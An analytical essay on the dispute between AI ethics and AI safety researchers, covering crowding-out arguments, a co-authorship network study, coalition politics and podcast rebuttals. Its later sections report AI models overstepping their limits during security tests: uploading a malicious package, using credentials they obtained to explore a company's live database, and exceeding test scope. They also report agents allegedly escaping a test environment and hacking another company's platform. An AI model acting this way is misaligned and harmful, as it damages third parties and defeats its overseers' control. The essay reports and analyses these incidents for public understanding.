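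This is a useful way to break down a vague complaint, but it isn't much of an independent check. The paper relies on Grunewald for its evidence about attention and funding, and one of its authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter. Some of its examples are also dated. Newsom signed a law on catastrophic risk a year after his veto, and the voluntary standards that executives signed at the White House in September 2026 resemble the second effect rather closely. Neither event shows that talk of extinction caused the outcome or set back work on present harms, but a critic would have more examples to cite now than in January 2025.

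### A disagreement about the danger

If the evidence for crowding out is this weak, why is the complaint so common? Häggström observes that complaints surged after the pause letter and the extinction statement. This is a problem for Piper's explanation, because AI was by then getting far more public attention than when she wrote. Her explanation can still hold if people resent losing their share of attention, as in the invented example. But people do not usually resent a larger share going to something they consider urgent.

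The ethicists' statements suggest instead that they call existential risk a distraction because they doubt the danger is real. Swoboda and colleagues quote Melanie Mitchell, who said in 2024 that the claim that AI might destroy humanity was "very unlikely and speculative", and then that concentrating on it takes attention away from what matters. An article from the University of Edinburgh presents a similar argument. Its author does not believe we are "anywhere close" to artificial general intelligence and therefore considers existential risk largely a distraction. Someone who thought extinction was a serious possibility might still want more money for work on bias, but would be unlikely to call the warnings a distraction.

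An effective altruist who replied to Piper on the EA Forum that August made a similar point from the other side. The writer agreed that the camps should cooperate but denied that they work on closely related problems. AI ethics, the writer argued, deals with bounded problems, such as a lender treating women unfairly, where the harm has limits and the institutions that could correct it remain in place. The alignment problem is unbounded because a system with the wrong goals could do almost anything, including removing people's ability to correct it. The writer also thought that catastrophe was the default outcome of building such a system, so an advanced AI that merely reproduced America's systemic racism would be among the best 0.01% of outcomes.

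That estimate makes sense only to someone who already accepts the writer's view of the danger. To others it sounds like indifference to racism, and more press coverage or funding wouldn't change that. Calling the ethicists' problems bounded also assumes part of what is in dispute. Ethicists worry about surveillance and the concentration of power in a few companies, which can weaken the courts, newspapers and legislatures that are supposed to limit such harms.

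Grunewald came to think that arguing about distraction was itself a distraction. He wrote that ethicists object to existential risk because they think it is unreal or unknowable, not because it lies in the future. By his reasoning, agreement about the size of the risk would end the dispute. If everyone accepted that there was a better than 10% chance of all humans dying within a few decades, they would agree to make it a priority, and if everyone thought the chance was minuscule, nobody would want it in policy debates.

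He is probably right about the charge of distraction but not about the whole quarrel. If Gebru became convinced that advanced AI might kill everyone, she could still blame the AI companies and their funders for creating the danger, and would have even more reason to. People who agreed on the probability could also disagree about whether to halt research, license a few companies or break them up. Agreement is easy if the risk is near zero or near certain, but if the camps settled on a 1% chance of extinction, they would still have to decide how much present harm to tolerate to reduce it.

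Disagreement about the risk still explains the quarrel better than scarcity does, because it accounts for who complains about whom. Scarcity alone would lead the camps to resent each other equally, but Häggström found that most demands for the other side to step back come from ethicists. Safety researchers generally accept that biased AI systems exist, even if they think other problems matter more. Many ethicists do not accept that extinction is a real possibility, so they see even a small budget for preventing it as a waste. Scarcity probably makes this disagreement angrier, especially inside companies, where a few teams compete for the same posts and executives' time.

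### The comparison with climate research

Grunewald was unconvinced by comparisons like Piper's between AI and climate research. Almost everyone who works on the current effects of warming also believes in the future ones, so there is hardly a separate group to resent the attention future effects get. Environmentalists who care only about immediate problems such as habitat loss sometimes complain that climate change gets all the attention. They might have a point, since air pollution contributes to about 10% of deaths worldwide.

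Climate change and AI also differ in their remedies. Cutting emissions reduces both today's heat waves and the worst warming projected for the next century, because the same gases cause both, whereas correcting a biased credit model does nothing to control a more powerful system. The reply to Piper on the EA Forum added that governments already know many of the solutions to climate change and had begun to pay for them, that warming threatens human existence only in unlikely extreme cases, and that it unfolds much more slowly than a dangerous advance in AI might.

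Climate policy has had a quarrel of this kind, though. In the 1990s many campaigners regarded talk of adapting to warming as a distraction from preventing it, and Al Gore called faith in adaptation "a kind of laziness". The taboo weakened as it became clear that some warming was unavoidable and that countries would need both to adapt and to prevent further warming. This is encouraging for Piper's hope that a divided field can become healthier, but it suggests that such a change depends more on growing agreement about the danger than on abundant attention. The comparison still reasonably illustrates what she wanted, but it is poor evidence for her explanation of why AI didn't have it.

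### Piper's assumptions in late 2026

The facts in dispute have also changed since 2022. Piper wrote then that AI systems were too weak and isolated to do much harm unless they repeated the faults in their training data or people misused them.

The 2026 break-ins by Claude models fit neither kind of harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published in September, covers four incidents in which the models got into real organisations' systems during security tests. Claude's instructions described the test environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on its released models.

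In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. Security Affairs' *A New Claude‘s Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm* reports that 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. Most of them probably belonged to security companies that routinely scan new packages. One company's scanner exposed its login credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to explore the company's live database. Anthropic said the model had "behaved recklessly". Nobody had asked it to attack that company, and it had no information about the company until the package gave it access.

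Sceptics can reasonably blame the tests for Anthropic's incidents, which the company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes partly to a failure of operational security and partly to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm for a narrow task. Serious cases also appear to be rare. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged by the scan, and found no other incidents as severe. It also agreed to let METR, an independent evaluator, investigate the incidents with wide access to transcripts and staff, which matters because Anthropic is otherwise judging its own product.

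In a separate case at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope of a test in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). A misconfiguration cannot explain this case, because the institute had deliberately given the model internet access. So Piper's description of weak, isolated systems is out of date. But the incidents do not show that the models have lasting goals of their own, or that they could take control from people trying to stop them.

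Piper's earliest date for disaster, a few decades away, also looks dated. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They mean roughly the point when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the best human team without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. These forecasts are about capability, but the forecasters expect danger to follow closely because they do not think companies are on track to align such a system.

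Their main evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and that AI causes perhaps 80% of the acceleration. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. Even the forecasters' most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of so much acceleration from AI by November. The forecasters published quickly, warned of possible errors and could not say with confidence why their model had been wrong. Their estimates have also changed a lot in a short time. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress was at about 65% of the pace in their scenario for 2027, and they later raised this to about 75%. By November they thought the acceleration caused by AI was five months ahead of the scenario. The exact dates deserve little confidence, but many safety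 researchers no longer see the danger they fear as decades away.

Sceptics can accept these capabilities and still doubt the last step, from a system that breaks into companies to one that ends or permanently disempowers humanity. Anthropic itself judged the risk of significantly harmful outcomes from misaligned actions by an earlier model, Mythos Preview, to be "very low, but higher than for previous models". The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* quotes that judgement and criticises Anthropic for comparing the model to a seasoned mountain guide, which makes software sound human and its risks sound voluntary. It instead compares us to passengers on a plane, with AI as the engine.

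Piper's explanation depends on the assumption that the public barely understood or noticed the problem, and that is the assumption that has changed most. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in September that a junior Anthropic employee's warning that AI could end humanity had drawn 142 million views on X, and that many members of Congress had called for new regulation. Views don't show that people understood the problem, and these went to a warning about extinction, so an ethicist who cares about her field's share of attention might take no comfort from them.

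## Whether the rift has narrowed or hardened since 2022

The quarrel reached a much wider audience in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Elon Musk signed it, but Semafor noted that the leaders of the companies doing most to sell the technology did not. ITPro Today's *Doomsday to Utopia*, a guide to the industry's factions, reported a suspicion that Musk wanted the pause so that his own planned AI lab could catch up.

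The letter's first footnote cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. Gebru, Bender and two of their co-authors on that paper replied within days. They agreed with some of the letter's requests, such as watermarks to help people tell synthetic media from real, but thought hype and fearmongering overshadowed those requests. They wanted laws that would make companies disclose their training data and hold them responsible for what their products do.

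In May hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. This time the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed. It committed them to nothing specific, whereas a pause would have stopped their main work. Ethicists who already thought such warnings served the companies had some reason to feel vindicated.

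The evidence on whether the rift has narrowed since 2022 is mixed. Safety organisations now campaign politically alongside unions, churches and consumer groups, but the best-known ethicists are no friendlier to the safety camp in public than they were. There is good evidence that researchers in the two camps mostly work apart, but almost none on whether they are moving closer.

### Research

The main evidence comes from Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025). They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, searched them for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, and had a language model discard papers that were not mainly about either subject, which left 6,442. They classed a paper as pure safety if it matched only safety keywords, pure ethics if it matched only ethics keywords, and mixed if it matched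 both. They classed each author the same way, using the combined matches from all of that author's papers. They then linked co-authors among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in the set.

Their main result is a homophily of 83.1%, the share of collaborations that joined people of the same camp. The two groups of specialists are similar in size, so random pairing would give about half, and the preference for one's own camp looks strong.

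But 51% of the authors in this network are mixed, and Roytburg and Miller do not explain how those authors enter the 83.1% figure. Their other results show that it leaves out links to mixed authors. They report that 73.5% of safety authors' links stay within safety and 68.2% of ethics authors' links stay within ethics. If links to mixed authors are excluded, these percentages imply about 277 links within safety and 214 within ethics for every 100 links between the two groups. That puts 491 of 591 links, or 83.1%, within a single group, which matches the reported figure exactly. The same calculation reproduces the 71.2% that they report for a similar network of papers.

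So the headline figure covers only collaborations between two specialists and excludes any that involve someone who has published on both subjects. If everyone had the same number of co-authors and chose them at random, about three-quarters of all collaborations would include such a person. "Over four out of every five collaborations" is therefore wrong as a description of the whole field.

The mixed authors are not necessarily trying to reconcile the two camps, though. The safety keywords include "testing", "validation" and "interpretability", so a researcher who tests a hiring model for gender bias could easily count as mixed. Someone with many papers also has more chances to match both lists. The safety group similarly includes people who study how users trick chatbots into breaking their rules, many of whom may never have thought much about extinction. These groups are looser than the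 two camps Piper described, and the hostility she wrote about might be worse or milder among people who actually hold those camps' views.

Roytburg and Miller also argue that the connections between the camps are fragile. They traced the shortest chains of co-authors between safety authors and ethics authors, and found that the best-connected 1% of authors carried 58.0% of these chains. When they shuffled the camp labels at random among the same authors, the top 1% still carried 52.9%. For the top 5%, the figures were 88.1% and 86.4%. Most of the concentration therefore has nothing to do with safety or ethics, because almost any network of co-authors depends on a few prolific people. Removing the 100 best-connected authors cut the top 1%'s share to zero, which they present as a sign of extreme fragility, but the same happened with the labels shuffled.

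The measure of distance is better evidence of a gap. Within five co-authorship steps, 16.9% of pairs made up of a safety author and an ethics author were connected, against 21.5% expected by chance. But only 15.0% of pairs of ethics authors were connected at that distance, compared with 23.6% of pairs of safety authors, so by this measure ethics authors were slightly closer to safety authors than to each other. Part of the apparent divide may just reflect how scattered the field of AI ethics is. At seven steps, the difference between cross-camp pairs and the average pair within a camp was no longer statistically significant.

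None of these measures shows change over time. Roytburg and Miller count how many safety and ethics papers appeared each year, but they pool all six years when they measure collaboration. Comparing collaboration in 2020–2022 with 2023–2025 would have tested fairly directly whether the rift hardened after the pause letter. They also list "broad support for the 2023 research moratorium" as something the two communities share, which is hard to reconcile with the reply from Gebru, Bender and their colleagues.

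The paper's recommendations are close to Piper's. It proposes using interpretability research, which studies the inner workings of models, to audit them for unfairness. It also proposes building tests that require a model both to resist misuse and to treat groups fairly, and it praises the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) as a place where the camps can meet.

Alex Turner (turntrout), a safety researcher, had a less encouraging experience there. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, he explains that he resigned because the company sold AI to the military without restrictions against killer robots or mass spying. Earlier, he was at an IASEAI conference when the Pentagon threatened Anthropic for refusing to hand over its AI on such terms, and he lobbied IASEAI's leaders to support Anthropic. They announced that members would vote on a statement, and a show of hands was almost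 unanimous in favour. According to Turner, the vote never happened and the association went silent.

This is one participant's account, and an association may have had reasons to stay out of a dispute over a government contract. Still, a safety researcher gave up his job over weapons and surveillance, which ethicists have worked on for years, and he complained that "AI ethics leaders" did nothing. His case fits the safety camp's complaint that ethics work is for show, but contradicts the ethicists' complaint that safety researchers ignore real problems.

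### Politics

The Future of Life Institute made a much broader appeal in 2026 than it had with the pause letter. A coalition agreed on 33 principles at a meeting in New Orleans and published them on 4 March (Hardin, 2026, *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition*).

The Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and "strong public buy-in". It also calls for off-switches on powerful systems and rejects designs that can copy themselves or resist shutdown. But most of its principles concern nearer-term harms. Companies would have to test chatbots before release for effects such as increased suicidal thinking, label AI content that people might mistake for human work, and let people delete their personal data from training sets. Developers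 would be legally liable for defects. One principle is headed "No Regulatory Capture", and Gebru has also accused the companies of regulatory capture.

Ethicists have wanted many of these things for years, so the declaration is a real concession to their agenda. But none of its 33 principles mentions bias or discrimination, although Piper had named AI bias as one of the two main subjects of AI ethics. Apart from general demands for transparency and liability, nothing in it would obviously have helped the women whom Amazon's recruiting tool marked down. The coalition runs from the American labour movement to conservative broadcasters, and its members may have found it easier to agree on children and privacy than on discrimination, though the announcement does not discuss this.

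The endorsers do include one important critic of AI safety. Meredith Whittaker, who had called the extinction warnings a ghost story, signed alongside Yoshua Bengio, a deep-learning pioneer who signed both 2023 statements, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist long associated with AI safety. Hardin does not name Gebru, Bender or Buolamwini, but he names only 11 individuals and mentions more than 100 others. Whittaker need not have changed her mind about extinction, since the signatories agree only "with the spirit" of the principles. Her signature suggests that the two sides can support common rules without agreeing on how likely catastrophe is.

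Most of the others come from neither research camp. They include Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. The organisations include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and Public Citizen, a consumer group founded by Ralph Nader, who also endorsed the declaration.

Public Citizen went further in November, when it and three other groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco. The groups want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models, according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026). The other plaintiffs include Heat Initiative, which campaigns for children's safety online, and the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns on the risks of advanced systems.

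Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with the July incident in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and hacked another company's platform. It also alleges that AI agents got into an Australian government healthcare database, sent a false report to the Philadelphia police and bypassed a paywall to reach Georgia's vote counts. The plaintiffs also cite the companies' own statements that AI could one day destroy humanity. They argue that no other industry may treat its unsafe products as inevitable, "much less ones that could kill us all".

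The lawsuit combines the two camps' arguments in an unusual way. The plaintiffs rely on a consumer-protection law and incidents that have already happened, as an ethicist might when attacking a faulty product, but the remedy they want is close to the one in the pause letter. They are also trying to hold companies liable under existing law, which Gebru says the companies want to avoid. Their use of executives' warnings is more awkward for her, because if the warnings are marketing, as she believes, they are poor evidence of danger. However, a company could be embarrassed to tell a judge that it had exaggerated.

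The suit doesn't show that researchers in the two camps have reconciled, because none of the four plaintiffs is a research group. The same is mostly true of the declaration. The groups that have newly joined the debate can support both sets of demands because they took no part in the earlier dispute. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the safety movement's new allies "don't necessarily share" its most extreme fears, and that videos it paid for did not always discuss them. The Future of Life Institute had funded 30 media projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month. Some of this broad support may therefore last only as long as the funding and the vaguer message do. But the allies share an opponent in the political funds backed by Meta, OpenAI and technology figures close to Trump, which attack the safety movement as "doomers".

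The debate clearly no longer divides into just two camps. McQue (2026), in *The AI safety debate is confusing*, a guide for the American public broadcaster NPR, describes "a range of competing voices and ideologies" rather than two opposing sides. Its illustration includes Gebru, Hinton and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, but also Bannon and the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks. Justen, in *A guide to the AI tribes*, notes that Bannon and the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren took the same side on an AI bill. Guides to the debate described more than two factions as early as 2023, but those were mostly within the technology world, and few could mobilize a union's members or a congregation.

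### Public argument

This broader politics has given some ethicists a new grievance. In late April 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders hosted a panel on AI's existential threat, with speakers including Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. Sanders compared AI development to "a runaway train with no brakes". The following week, Bender and Hanna (2026) played and ridiculed clips from the panel in their podcast episode *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*. Their guest was Nathalie Maréchal, who works on technology policy at Northeastern University. Alex Hanna is director of research at Gebru's institute.

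Much of the episode is mockery, but it contains some arguments. Maréchal objected that the panel located the danger in the machine instead of in the people who build and profit from it. Nobody discusses nuclear weapons, she said, as though the bombs made the decisions. Hanna made a similar complaint about David Krueger, a panellist who had explained that companies are designing agents to work for long periods without oversight. She thought he should have asked who connects such software to critical systems. This is a good point about accountability, and the misconfigured tests at Anthropic support it, but it gives little reason to doubt the danger. Whoever connects an unpredictable agent to a hospital's network is responsible for the result, but the result still depends on what the agent does.

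Other objections were weaker. Bender thought arms control was a poor model for an AI treaty because governments would be promising to regulate companies rather than their own weapons. But governments made that kind of promise in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, when they agreed to phase out ozone-destroying chemicals that private companies made. Maréchal also falsely claimed an "overwhelming scientific consensus" that the danger is unreal. AI researchers are divided, and two of the most prominent, Bengio and Hinton, take the danger seriously.

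Maréchal's comments about alliances matter most for the rift. She argued that Sanders can see that the technology does harm, and that because effective altruists are fighting the technology industry's right wing, progressives conclude that effective altruists must be their friends. She called this a fallacy and thought it was more tempting because effective altruists were funding congressional campaigns, fellowships and think tanks. Bender added that neither side in that fight represented most people's interests. In 2023 Bender and her colleagues had complained that good proposals were mixed up with hype, but now the complaint was that people who care about present harms were joining a safety campaign at all.

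The dispute is also partly a competition for attention. Hanna was frustrated that Sanders mentioned data centres and labour only in asides, and Maréchal had admired an earlier press conference where Sanders and union leaders concentrated on workers. When Sanders said the Senate had held no serious discussion of the threat, Bender and Hanna replied that one of Senator Chuck Schumer's nine forums on AI had been devoted to it. That is not a large share, and their remembering it as too much fits the view that they really object to the subject itself.

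The argument grew louder in September, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning that spread widely on X. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described an "online panic" as people learned that leading AI researchers put the odds of catastrophe at 10%, 20% or sometimes far higher. Sanders agreed with Coxon and promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence (Fortune, 2026). Within days, Altman, Amodei and Musk had also called for a slowdown.

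Lennard (2026) responded with a careful version of the distraction argument in the Intercept article *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*. She set aside whether the executives believed their warnings and wrote that talk of existential risk was "a highly convenient way" to avoid dealing with known harms. She found the timing suspicious, because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines.

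Lennard doesn't accuse anyone of lying, so the evidence that many of the warnings are sincere doesn't contradict her argument. Her point about the timing is less persuasive. A resigning employee started that week's alarm, and Coxon told people that it was not a "marketing stunt". Lennard herself notes that AI companies' shares had fallen. A slowdown would also probably mean fewer new data centres, at least for a while, so opponents of data centres might gain more from the executives' proposal than she allows, if the executives meant it.

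Gebru did not soften either. In her October interview with Democracy Now!, just after she won a Right Livelihood Award for her work on AI's harms, she called the spreading claims of existential risk overblown. A month later, in a conversation with Duran about the environmental damage done by data centres, she said the centres were not really necessary.

However, Gebru, Bender and Hanna are a small, closely connected group. Two of them work at the same institute, and Gebru and Bender are co-authors. They cannot represent everyone who studies AI's present harms, and Whittaker, a prominent critic, signed on to a coalition that they distrust. The harms under discussion have also changed. Piper's examples in 2022 were a credit card and a recruiting tool, while Lennard's were data centres, schools and "AI war machines". Turner, from the safety side, had resigned over the last of these.
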